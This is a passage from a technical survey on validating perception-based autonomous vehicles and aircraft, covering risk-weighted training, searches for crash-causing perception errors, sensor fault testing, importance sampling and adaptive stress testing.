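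The other use is to choose the training data. They draw states at random and keep each with a probability proportional to its weight w, so most of the training examples come from states where an error would matter.

For each method, they trained five networks at each of five values of α and measured how many steps the pendulum stayed upright, with a maximum of 500. The table gives the mean and its standard error.

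| Use of the risk function | Training examples | Ordinary training | Best value of α | Range of means over all five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk term in the loss | 10,000 | 234 ± 62 | 492 ± 6 | 391 to 492 |
| Risk-weighted sampling | 50 | 152 ± 89 | 500 ± 0 | 273 to 500 |

Every value of α improved on ordinary training, but 492 and 500 are each the best of five results, and they come from different values of α. The other four means for risk-weighted sampling ranged from 273 to 438 and had large standard errors, so the perfect score may be partly due to luck.

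Performance fell when α was too high. Corso and colleagues suggest that the calculation then becomes too pessimistic. If it assumes the worst about all later errors, failure appears unavoidable from almost every state, so the network's accuracy in any of them has little effect on the computed risk.

### Avoiding another aircraft

In a more realistic test, a simulated aircraft must use a camera to detect and avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The detector is a version of YOLO, a widely used object-detection network, trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Once the detector finds the intruder, the aircraft interrogates the intruder for the rest of the information the controller needs, so the only error in the calculation is a failure to detect the intruder. The controller can order a climb or descent at 8 metres per second, and it does nothing if the detector reports no aircraft.

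The cost is 150 minus the vertical distance in metres between the aircraft when they meet. To estimate the probability that the detector misses the other aircraft, Corso and colleagues ran an ordinarily trained detector on 10,000 images and fitted a small neural network to the results. The network predicts a miss from the difference in height and the time left before the aircraft meet.

A detector normally reports an aircraft when its confidence p exceeds a threshold. That rule doesn't suit training, because a small change in confidence usually changes nothing. The risk term therefore uses the confidence directly:

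risk = p × ρ(s, detected) + (1 − p) × ρ(s, missed)

The weight is highest when there is just enough time to avoid a collision. At 8 metres per second, a climb of 50 metres takes more than six seconds. If an intruder at the same height is three seconds away, detecting it makes little difference, so the weight is low.

They tested the detectors in 1,000 nearly head-on encounters. Without evasive action, every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision, which they define as passing within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally. They trained three networks with each method and measured precision and recall on separate images.

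| Training | Near collisions compared with ordinary training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 78% | 38% |
| Risk term in the loss | slightly fewer | 82% | 37% |
| Risk-weighted images | 33% fewer | 77% | 39% |
| Both | 37% fewer | 79% | 39% |

Near collisions fell by more than a third although recall, the share of intruders detected, barely changed. The detector did better when a detection mattered. Precision didn't fall, so the improvement did not come from reporting aircraft more often.

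Most of the gain came from the choice of images. The risk term may have helped less than it did for the pendulum because training can shift an error in an angle to the safer side but can only make misses rarer. The result also depends on a weak baseline, which missed 62% of the intruders in the separate images. The encounters took place in the same simulator and around the same airport as the training images, so the 37% may not carry over to real cameras.

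### Beyond a grid of states

The aircraft calculation covers about 108,000 grid points and takes less than ten seconds. Road traffic would need a far larger grid because each additional vehicle adds at least four numbers, two for its position and two for its velocity. With 20 values for each of four numbers, every additional vehicle multiplies the number of grid points by 160,000. A coarser grid would need less computation, but it could miss the half second in which a detection stops being useful. Corso and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with a learned approximation.

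In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) train a neural network, SPARQ, to evaluate the safety of a car's plan when perception may have failed. They designed it to work in real time.

Another way to avoid the grid is to learn directly from simulated drives. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, put a detector and a controller in a car in CARLA. When a wrong detection leads to rule violations, they add up the violations from that moment to the end of the run. The larger the total, the more strongly the training pushes the detector towards the correct answer. The total is a sample of the error's long-run consequences, so the method needs neither a grid nor an assumed error distribution.

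Compared with training on detection accuracy alone, this training lowered the collision score from 42.8 to 25.1 in clear weather and from 303.6 to 47.4 in fog, which the training did not include. The score adds up the car's squared speed while it is in contact with an object. In clear weather, the detector's accuracy rose from 54% to 84% on the objects that the rules covered, such as cars ahead in the same lane, but fell from 66% to 58% on the others. Training on both goals at once helped in fog but not in clear weather, where the collision score was 45.7.

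Fan and colleagues report no margins of error for these scores, and they trained on only 100 ten-second runs. An error that causes a crash once in a thousand runs would probably never have come up in training. Dynamic programming would include it with the right probability if the error distribution is correct.

Liao and colleagues train SparseDrive with an added penalty that depends only on distance, which avoids calculating long-run risk. In the stronger version of the penalty, if a car's centre is 10 metres away, the part at 8 metres counts about five times as much as the part at 12 metres. The penalty is simple enough to use in a large driving model, but it gives the near side of a car parked in a side street as much extra weight as the rear of the car ahead.

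For some purposes, a developer needs to know how well a perception system has to perform for the whole aircraft to be safe, rather than the risk of each error. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) estimate this in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*. They treat the simulator as a black box, so they need no equations for the aircraft or the controller. In a collision-avoidance test, their method was more accurate and more efficient than two established ones.

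### When the assumed errors are wrong

Corso and colleagues assume that each error depends only on the current state. Under this assumption, a first half second of misses in the braking example has an average cost of 0.8. If each miss instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the cost is 13.0, about 15 times as high. A tester can correct this by making the previous error part of the state. That is easy for a simple miss, but a tracker stores the position and speed of every object, and the grid would have to include all of them. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover perception systems that combine information over time in this way.

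Errors also depend on conditions outside the state. *AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) extended the aircraft test to 8,640 encounters in four regions, with six types of cloud cover and three types of intruder. Near collisions were most common in the late afternoon, when detection was also worst. If an error model depends only on height and time, it averages over such differences and underestimates the risk in poor light. Better detection did not always mean fewer near collisions. Boeing 737s were the easiest intruders to detect, but their near-collision rate fell between those of the two smaller aircraft.

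Retraining creates a further mismatch, because the new detector makes different errors from the one used to build the error model. Engineers could recalculate the risk after each round of training, which would take little computation for a problem as small as the aircraft one.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) leave the perception system unchanged and correct for its errors while the car is driving. A second neural network estimates which true states could have produced the current perception output, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. If the detector puts the car ahead at 12 metres but the true distance could be from 9 to 14, the ego vehicle drives as if the distance were 9 metres. The risk measure is based on how close the ego vehicle is to leaving its lane or hitting the car ahead, and doesn't include future costs.

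Miao and colleagues tested this in 54 car-following scenarios in CARLA. Without the correction, the car drove safely in all nine scenarios with clear skies but crashed or left its lane in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 (73%) safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set. They chose the bad weather because it made perception fail, so the 73% success rate doesn't apply to ordinary driving.

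They prove that the correction keeps the car safe if the estimated set always contains the true state and if any command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others. In their tests, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The condition on commands is reasonable for braking behind another car, but it could fail if a lorry is following closely, because braking hard for a car that is farther away than assumed could cause a rear-end collision.

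### Changing the controller instead

Corso and colleagues' risk values all apply to a single controller, so an engineer who changes that controller has to recalculate them. But the controller may be the easier part to improve.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares settings of a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway. For each setting, it calculates the starting states from which the worst perception errors within given bounds could push the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline. A controller that reacts strongly to sideways deviation over-corrects when the position estimate is wrong. One that reacts strongly to heading deviation can let the aircraft drift off course while it appears to be aligned. At least one of the settings tested stays safe even under the worst of these errors.

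Unlike a CVaR, this analysis gives a guarantee as long as the errors stay within the bounds. But it treats a state as unsafe even if failure requires a long and very unlikely sequence of errors, so an engineer cannot use it to decide which failures to fix first.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses a learned version of the same kind of analysis to find failures of a camera-guided taxiing aircraft. It then trains a monitor on these failures to switch to a backup controller in similar situations. This monitor worked better than ones that look for large prediction errors or high uncertainty, because neither necessarily makes the whole system fail.

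## Searching for the perception errors that make the whole system fail

Unlike Corso and colleagues' risk values, a falsifier doesn't require equations of motion or an assumed distribution of errors. It tests perception errors in simulation and keeps those that end in a crash. The search has to be targeted, because most errors are harmless and it can't cover every possible camera image. Dreossi and colleagues first find the situations in which the car depends on its camera, then look for images that fool the neural network in those situations. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) edit the list of objects that the planner receives instead of searching for images.

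### Where the camera decides the outcome

Dreossi and colleagues begin by replacing the neural network with two stand-ins, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. A falsifier runs the car with each and maps the starting conditions from which it meets the requirement. The difference between the two maps is the region of uncertainty:

region of uncertainty = inputs that are safe with the perfect classifier − inputs that are also safe with the always-wrong one

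In their braking example, the car's radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and its camera warns of obstacles farther away. The table uses a simplified version in which the car ahead has already stopped and the ego vehicle brakes at 8 metres per second squared as soon as either sensor reports that car. The requirement is to avoid contact.

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Starting 20 m away | Starting 40 m away | Starting 60 m away |
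|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 | safe | safe | safe |
| 20 | 25 | crash | safe | safe |
| 25 | 39 | crash | depends on the camera | depends on the camera |
| 30 | 56 | crash | crash | depends on the camera |

At 15 and 20 metres per second, the radar alone gives enough warning unless the ego vehicle starts too close to stop. At 25 metres per second, the vehicle needs 39 metres to stop, so only the camera can give enough warning. The camera's output affects the outcome in only three of the twelve cases, so the search needs to test the network only on pictures that match those three. The cases marked "crash" are also counterexamples, but better perception would not prevent those crashes.

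The region does not account for severity. At 30 metres per second and 40 metres away, the ego vehicle crashes with or without the camera's warning, but the warning lowers the impact speed from 20.5 to 16.1 metres per second. This removes 38% of the impact energy, yet the case falls outside the region because both runs violate the requirement. A severity-weighted version could include it by comparing impact speeds.

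### Pictures that fool the network

The next step is to find misclassifications inside the region. Dreossi and colleagues generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying only the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They spread 1,000 pictures evenly over the possible combinations and ran two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on all of them. They then interpolated between the results to get a rough map of where each network fails. On 300 new pictures, the map differed from AlexNet's results 9% of the time and from Inception-v3's 17% of the time.

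AlexNet usually recognised a car in the left or right lane but often missed one in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues then put such misclassifications back into the closed-loop simulation, with a stationary car ahead, and measured robustness by the distance between the cars. They report these six examples.

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
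| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | crash |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | crash |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | crash |
| 24 | 35 | +7.40 | harmless |
| 25 | 45 | +7.67 | harmless |
| 28 | 50 | +9.93 | harmless |

A misclassification can be harmless even inside the region of uncertainty. The always-wrong classifier misses the car throughout the run, but a real network may recognise it once the ego vehicle gets closer.

To check that the misclassification had caused the crash, Dreossi and colleagues moved the lead car to the side of the road, where AlexNet recognised it. With speed and distance unchanged, robustness rose from −23.86 to +9.09 in the second run and from −24.38 to +12.41 in the third.

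The simulated distance evidently continues below zero after contact, so a robustness of −24.60 means that the ego vehicle needed about 25 more metres to stop. Under constant braking, the square of the impact speed is proportional to this shortfall, so robustness does indicate severity here. But the figures also cast doubt on the simulated brakes, because a car travelling at 25 mph stops in about 16 metres even if it brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, and the radar has a range of 30 metres.

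Inception-v3 missed fewer cars than AlexNet. One of its errors was isolated among pictures that it classified correctly. In that picture, the car ahead was 4.88 metres away. The ego vehicle relies on radar at that distance, so the error had no effect. The vehicle would have crashed from any starting speed between 4 and 40 mph, with or without the misclassification.

In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to recognise cows on 800 road images, and it was right on 95% of the 200 images kept for validation. They skipped the region of uncertainty and varied the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture. Most of the misclassified pictures led to a collision with the cow, though the paper gives no count. This car had no radar as a backup, which probably explains why so few of the errors were harmless.

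### From a search to a run-time check or a proof

*Check Your Blind Spots* uses a similar region while the car is driving. Its software places a hypothetical object at each point of a grid on the road and checks whether the planner's action would change. For a braking car, the points where the action would change form a corridor ahead whose length depends on the car's speed. The corridor disappears once the car is braking as hard as it can, because another object could not make it brake harder.

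The detector then examines at high resolution only this part of the image and the detected objects that the current action depends on. On three driving datasets, this gave the same action as high-resolution detection over the whole image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. But the corridor covers only the next action, so a missed object that would matter two seconds later can lie outside it.

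Falsification cannot prove that a car is safe, because a search that finds no crash may have missed one. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that their division of the problem could also support a proof, if a verifier could handle the two stand-in systems and then cover the whole region of uncertainty.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also combines search with proof. It divides the starting states into cells and searches each cell for a failure. If it finds one, it marks the whole cell unsafe, even though parts of it may be safe. To prove a cell safe, it calculates bounds on every image a learned camera model could produce, the controller's possible responses and the states that could follow. The proof applies only to the camera model, and a real camera may produce images outside those bounds.

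### Editing the planner's input

Sadeghi and colleagues look for crashes that happen even though perception scores well on standard benchmarks. For each object in each frame, their search can delete the object, shift it or rotate it. The goal is to

maximise the detection score, on condition that the run still breaks a driving rule

The search starts with a large perception error and reduces it. Starting from perfect perception and adding small random errors would not work, because the car tolerates nearly all of them.

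The search first runs the scenario once for each object, with that object undetected throughout, and keeps the objects for which the car crashes. For each of these, it shortens the undetected period by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible times. It looks for the latest start that still leads to a crash, then for the earliest end. Finally, it tries random changes that turn some of the misses back into detections with small errors in position and orientation. It keeps a change if the score rises and the car still crashes. To save time, it runs a new simulation only if the change would have raised the score in the previous run.

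In the braking example, suppose a run has 100 frames, the car ahead brakes from frame 40, and the ego vehicle keeps braking once it has started. If perception misses the car ahead in every frame, the ego vehicle hits it at 15.5 metres per second. Bisection finds that the detection gap can start as late as frame 40 and needs to last only 16 frames. Each of the two bisections takes about seven simulations, while testing every possible gap would take 5,050.

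But the shorter gap also leads to a milder collision, at 4 metres per second. Because the search minimises the error and accepts any violation, it tends to end at the boundary between a crash and a near miss. A tester who wants severe failures can change the rule to forbid only collisions faster than 10 metres per second, and the same bisection then ends with a gap of 26 frames.

Engineers can turn the length of the shortest dangerous gap in detections into a requirement for the detector. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash, so the detector must never miss the car 14 times in a row.

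A gap in detection can still affect the controller after the gap ends. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) made the vehicle ahead disappear for more than 0.4 seconds in simulated highway driving, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. A limit based only on the distance travelled during the gap would therefore be too lenient.

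### Two planners and five scenarios

Sadeghi and colleagues tested the search on two planners in CARLA. The first calculates an optimal path. They ran it in three scenarios: overtaking a stationary vehicle, turning left across traffic and turning right. The second follows a fixed path and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. They had it follow a vehicle moving at constant speed, then one that overtakes a stationary vehicle.

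Before the search, they tuned the system to cope with ordinary errors. They built a model of the perception errors made by BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar, and adjusted the system's settings until 100 randomly sampled runs of each scenario produced no collisions. This does not rule out a small chance of collision, because a scenario with a 3% chance of collision per run would still produce none in 100 runs about one time in 20.

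The search found crashes in all five scenarios. The table gives the results when it maximised the nuScenes detection score.

| Scenario | Missed detections after bisection | Score | Missed detections after random steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 172 of 465 | 0.79 | 148 of 475 | 0.81 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 69 of 682 | 0.94 | 67 of 682 | 0.94 |
| Overtaking | 63 of 341 | 0.89 | 22 of 728 | 0.96 |
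| Right turn | 70 of 817 | 0.95 | 27 of 627 | 0.97 |
| Left turn | 48 of 378 | 0.93 | 1 of 390 | 0.98 |

In the left turn, a single missed detection was enough to cause a crash. The other 389 detections were off by an average of only 6 centimetres and about 2 degrees. In most of the crashes, the detection score was above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's scores on real recordings, so a developer who looked only at the score would have rated the perception as excellent.

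Such small errors can cause a crash because of their timing. The search concentrated them in the moments when the ego vehicle was close to the vehicle it would hit, and added almost none to the other vehicles' positions. In some cases it shifted the reported position a little further in each frame, which distorts the tracker's estimate of speed. At 20 frames a second, for example, an extra 10 centimetres per frame adds 2 metres per second to the apparent speed.

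Sadeghi and colleagues also tried a stricter score, which penalises the longest continuous gap in detection. The search still found crashes in every scenario, because it could replace misses with position errors. In the vehicle-following scenario, misses fell from 148 to 63, but the average position error rose from 6 to 55 centimetres. A better score makes crashes harder to find, but the search can still shift the errors to wherever the score penalises them least.

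Sadeghi and colleagues saved computation by simulating the other vehicles once and replaying the same movements in every run. They saw very little difference from a full simulation, since the scenarios involved little interaction. The shortcut would be less reliable in dense traffic, where a driver behind the ego vehicle would react to its braking.

### Whether such errors are likely

Under the perception error model, the error sequences that led to crashes have likelihoods between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those of BEVFusion's real outputs, so they are not unusual. However, the high likelihood of a particular sequence doesn't mean that its type of failure is likely.

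The probability of a failure depends on how many sequences of perception errors lead to it, as well as on how likely each sequence is. Suppose a detector has an independent 99% chance of finding another car in each frame, and the vehicle using it crashes only if the detector misses one particular frame in a run of 390 and finds the car in all the others. That sequence has a probability of about 1 in 5,000, which makes it nearly a million times as likely as any particular sequence with four misses. Yet runs with four misses make up 20% of all runs, because there are about 950 million ways to place the misses.

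Position errors make this harder because they vary continuously, so any exact sequence of them has a probability of zero. The risk therefore depends on the total probability of all the sequences that cause a crash. To test how large the dangerous area around each dangerous sequence is, Sadeghi and colleagues randomly switched some detections to misses and some misses to detections, and shifted the positions. As the changes grew, the share of runs that still crashed fell quickly, while the detection score stayed high for longer. This means the dangerous sequences are fairly isolated, surrounded by harmless ones of similar quality.

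This suggests that each crash found by the search is rare, but such crashes may not be rare in total, because there may be very many of these small areas. Sadeghi and colleagues say they cannot show whether the total probability exceeds an acceptable limit. They see an advantage in separating the search for failures from the estimate of their probability, because no error model is fully reliable. This is a good reason to repair a weakness that the search exposes, such as a tracker that small shifts can mislead, but it gives an engineer no way to decide which of two weaknesses will cause more harm on the road.

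*EMPERROR* (2024) trains a generative model to imitate a camera-based detector, then searches the model's internal variables for errors that make a learned planner collide. To keep the errors plausible, it limits how unusual these variables may be. The errors that caused collisions were about as large as, or smaller than, the real detector's errors on the same recordings. In one example, they made the planner accelerate for no reason. The method makes individual errors more believable, but their total probability remains unknown.

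### What each search needs and what it can miss

| | Dreossi and colleagues | Sadeghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | A way to generate pictures that match the simulated scene, and the real network | The true positions of all objects, and a planner that takes a list of objects |
| Main cost | Two maps of the starting conditions, about 1,000 pictures per network, then a few closed-loop runs | One run per object, about 14 more for each object whose absence causes a crash (two bisections of about seven runs each, on 100 frames), then the random steps |
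| Evidence that the error is real | The network made it, on an artificial picture | A detection score or likelihood |
| Errors that it leaves out | Any caused by something that the pictures don't vary, such as rain | Phantoms, and errors that require two objects to disappear at once |

Both methods treat the system partly as a black box, since neither needs the planner's equations. Sadeghi and colleagues don't need the detector either once they have a model of its errors. Their method therefore takes less computation, but it can produce a sequence of errors that no camera image would cause. Dreossi and colleagues avoid this problem, but they test only a tiny part of what a camera can see, and they defined the link between distances and pictures by hand.

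Both methods assume that more missed detections are at least as dangerous as fewer. This is reasonable for a car that brakes behind another, but it can fail at a junction. Suppose the ego vehicle turns left across the path of an oncoming car. It may complete the turn in time if its detector misses the oncoming car throughout, but brake and stop in that car's path if the detector first picks it up halfway through. An always-wrong classifier would make this situation look safe, so the situation would fall outside the region of uncertainty. Sadeghi and colleagues' search would discard the oncoming car in its first step, because removing it completely doesn't cause a crash. A tester can reduce this risk by also trying a few short detection gaps at random times.

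### Faults in cameras and lidar

Many self-driving cars combine several sensors, so that one can compensate for another's errors. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) search for sensor faults that such a system can't compensate for. They tested Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, with 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of lidar fault, including raindrops on the lens and a lidar knocked out of position.

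They run each scenario with and without the fault and count a violation only if the car drives correctly without it. This serves much the same purpose as the perfect classifier, since it excludes crashes that would have happened anyway. A genetic algorithm then adjusts the details of the fault, such as the angle of a tilted sensor. It favours faults that bring the car closer in time to a collision and faults that push it farther from its normal path. The second criterion can lead the search towards harmless detours.

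The table gives the average number of violations for some of the faults, with 100 scenarios for each.

| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted sensor | 0.6 | 95 |
| Displaced sensor | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | – |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | – |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | – |
| Lost laser beams | – | 60.8 |

Apollo could correct for a misaligned camera but not for a misaligned lidar, which it depends on for distances. Even the least harmful lidar fault caused 51 violations. For every type of fault, the guided search found more violations than random sampling with the same number of attempts.

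Tian and colleagues then recreated some of the violations with a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, tilted the lidar and shone a bright light at both sensors. On average, 60% of the violations caused by the covered lens recurred, as did 82% of those caused by the tilted lidar and 92% of those caused by the light. They chose faults that had caused many violations in simulation, so the rates may be lower for other faults.

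The violation counts are a poor measure of severity because collisions, failures to reach the destination and interruptions to other road users all count equally. For example, when a colour fault made a green light look red, the car stopped at a junction and held up traffic, which counted the same as hitting a pedestrian.

### Injecting errors without a search

A simpler approach is to add errors at random and compare the collision rates. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, about half of them with added errors. The car crashed in about 1% of the runs without added errors. Missed vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, phantom detections by 2.2 and delayed information by 1.8.

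The effect depended heavily on which vehicle the error concerned. An error about the first crossing vehicle, whether a miss or a phantom, multiplied the odds by 6.1, while an error about the third reduced them to about a quarter. Averaging over all three vehicles would hide both effects, and a search that only looks for crashes would never find the reduction.

Errors that lasted for the whole run multiplied the odds by 3.9, compared with 2.3 for errors that came and went. The true effect of a lasting error is probably much larger, because only about 18% of the runs in this group contained one. Nascimento and colleagues decided at random, once per run, whether the error would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%.

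The other measure, the smallest distance to another vehicle, is harder to interpret. It fell by 1.62 metres when the probability of errors was 1% and by 1.52 metres when it was 25%. If the errors were responsible, more frequent errors should have had a larger effect. Something else probably differed between the runs with and without the error software.

### Crashes with objects that the car had detected

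A search over perception errors can find only failures that begin with such an error, and for some systems these may be a minority. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined the crashes of DiffusionDrive, a model that learns perception and planning together, in simulated encounters with a vehicle that poses a threat. In 95.9% of these crashes, the model had detected the vehicle it hit. The paper therefore leaves the model's perception unchanged and retrains only its planning.

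*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a larger role for perception. Across four planners, undetected objects accounted for 10.6% to 20.7% of collisions, and detected objects for 71% to 85%.

These figures don't rule out perception errors in the remaining cases. In the DiffusionDrive study, a vehicle counts as detected if the model found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. By that definition, the vehicle in Sadeghi and colleagues' left turn would also count as detected, although small perception errors caused the crash. To check whether perception is the cause, a tester can rerun a crash with perfect perception, as Dreossi and colleagues do at the start of their search. If the car still crashes, the planner or the situation caused the crash, and improving the detector won't prevent it.

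## Weighting the search by likelihood and severity

The searches described so far accept almost any crash. A tester with a limited number of simulations may prefer to look for the most likely failure, the worst one, or the failures that contribute most to the expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. In the table's example, each goal leads to a different failure.

| Failure | Probability | Cost | Expected harm | Share of samples, by probability | Share of samples, by probability × cost |
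|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0.0001 | 99% | 9% |
| B | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1% | 91% |
| C | 10⁻¹² | 10,000 | 0.00000001 | almost none | almost none |

A is the most likely failure and C is the most severe, but B has ten times the expected harm of A. A tester who samples failures by probability alone will see B about once in a hundred samples and may spend weeks repairing A.

Looking only for the worst failure is seldom useful, because some catastrophe is nearly always possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming driver who swerves into the car's lane at the last moment.

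### Importance sampling

Plain simulation draws each rollout with the probability it would have in normal driving. To estimate the probability of B to within about 10%, a tester would need 100 million rollouts. Importance sampling draws rollouts from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. Let p(τ) be the normal probability of a rollout τ, q(τ) its probability under the proposal, and c(τ) its cost, which is zero for a harmless rollout. The estimate of the expected harm μ is

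average over the sampled rollouts of c(τ) × p(τ) / q(τ)

The ratio p/q is the rollout's weight. If the proposal makes a rollout a thousand times too common, that rollout counts for a thousandth. The estimate is right on average because each rollout appears with probability q and contributes c × p/q. The q cancels, and adding up the rollouts gives the sum of p × c. This works for any proposal that gives every possible rollout with nonzero c some chance of appearing.

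The choice of proposal determines how much the estimate varies from one set of samples to the next. Its variance for a single rollout is

sum over τ of (c × p)² / q − μ²

This is zero if every sampled rollout contributes exactly μ, which requires c × p / q = μ. The best proposal is therefore

q*(τ) = c(τ) × p(τ) / μ

The tester should sample rollouts in proportion to probability times severity. The next table applies this to A and B and leaves out C, which adds almost nothing.

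| Failure | Chance under q* | Weight p/q* | Cost × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/11 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| B | 10/11 | 0.0000011 | 0.0011 |

Either failure gives the correct total of 0.0011, so a single sample is enough. If the tester instead samples the two failures by probability alone, each A contributes 0.0001 and each B 0.1. A set of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no B, in which case the estimate is an eleventh of the true value.

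If every failure has a cost of 1, μ is the probability of failure, and the best proposal samples failures in proportion to their probability. Most published methods are designed for this case, which ignores severity.

Testers cannot use the best proposal directly, because its formula contains μ, the number they want to find, and using it requires knowing in advance which rollouts fail. Practical methods therefore search for failures first or improve a proposal step by step.

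### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Researchers developed it for ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. In 2018 the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, the system airliners then carried. Lee and colleagues had tested prototypes for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was developing the system. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

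The method treats the search as a decision process. At each step, a learning algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as a pilot's next turn or a sensor error, and receives a reward:

- the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, at each step before the end
- a fixed reward, if the run ends in a failure
- minus the distance by which the run missed a failure, if it ends without one

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest total. The miss distance guides the search before it finds a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) also describes a version for ACAS X that leaves out the miss distance and gives every run that ends safely an infinite penalty.

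The final rewards have to be large compared with the logarithms. In the braking example, suppose each frame has an independent 1% chance of a miss. Each miss lowers the total reward by about 4.6 points and brings the cars only one metre closer, so with a penalty of one point per metre, the algorithm would learn to avoid misses altogether. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) gives a failure zero points and any other outcome −10,000, minus another 1,000 for each metre of distance. The table uses these values for 100 frames, with distance measured from the 2-metre limit.

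| Missed frames | Outcome | Sum of logarithms | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stops 15 m behind | −1 | −23,000 | −23,001 |
| 10 | stops 5 m behind | −47 | −13,000 | −13,047 |
| 14 | stops 1 m behind | −65 | 0 | −65 |
| 30 | hits the car ahead, which is still moving, at a closing speed of 12 m/s | −139 | 0 | −139 |

The highest-scoring failure is the mildest possible violation, in which the cars don't touch. Lee and colleagues state that their reward does not distinguish between degrees of failure. Once the search has found a failure, it looks only for a more likely one.

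A tester can include severity by replacing the fixed failure reward with the logarithm of the cost. The total is then the logarithm of probability times cost, so the search looks for the single run that contributes most to the expected harm. This makes little difference when misses are independent, because each further miss makes a run about 100 times less likely. But if a miss follows a miss 90% of the time, the most likely collision, apart from a bare touch, has a gap of 16 frames and a speed of 4 metres per second, while a gap of 18 frames, which leads to a collision at 6.9 metres per second, has the highest product of probability and closing speed. A gap of 20 frames is 19% less likely than one of 18 but raises the closing speed by only 15%, to 8 metres per second, because the car ahead is still moving when the ego vehicle hits it.

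### Solvers and results

Lee and colleagues' algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbances. At each branching point it chooses the disturbance with the highest value of

average total reward so far + k × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the branching point, n the number of times the algorithm has tried this disturbance, and k a constant. The second term favours disturbances that it has seldom tried. When the algorithm reaches a new point, it completes the run at random and uses the result to update the averages along the path.

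The ACAS X prototype was a compiled program with a hidden internal state. Lee and colleagues therefore had the algorithm choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead of the disturbances. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the algorithm can return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led to it.

In 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 near collisions, while plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. Some happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb started from below the other. In encounters between three aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received an order to climb at the same rate, which did not separate them. The developers already knew of this fault, which arises because the aircraft coordinate in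 pairs.

Koren and colleagues extended the method to cars, simulating a pedestrian crossing in front of a car with noisy sensors. They replaced the tree search with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which found likelier collisions in fewer simulation steps. Both solvers exploited a known weakness of the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road.

The network still needed access to the simulator's state, and it had to be retrained for every starting condition. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed both limits with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of its earlier choices. A single network covers cars that start from 26 to 44 metres before the crossing, at speeds from 8 to 14 metres per second.

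### Unavoidable crashes and repeats

Adaptive stress testing often returns crashes that no driver could have prevented, and it tends to find the same kind repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) shows both faults in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures found with the standard reward, the car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian moved too close to it.

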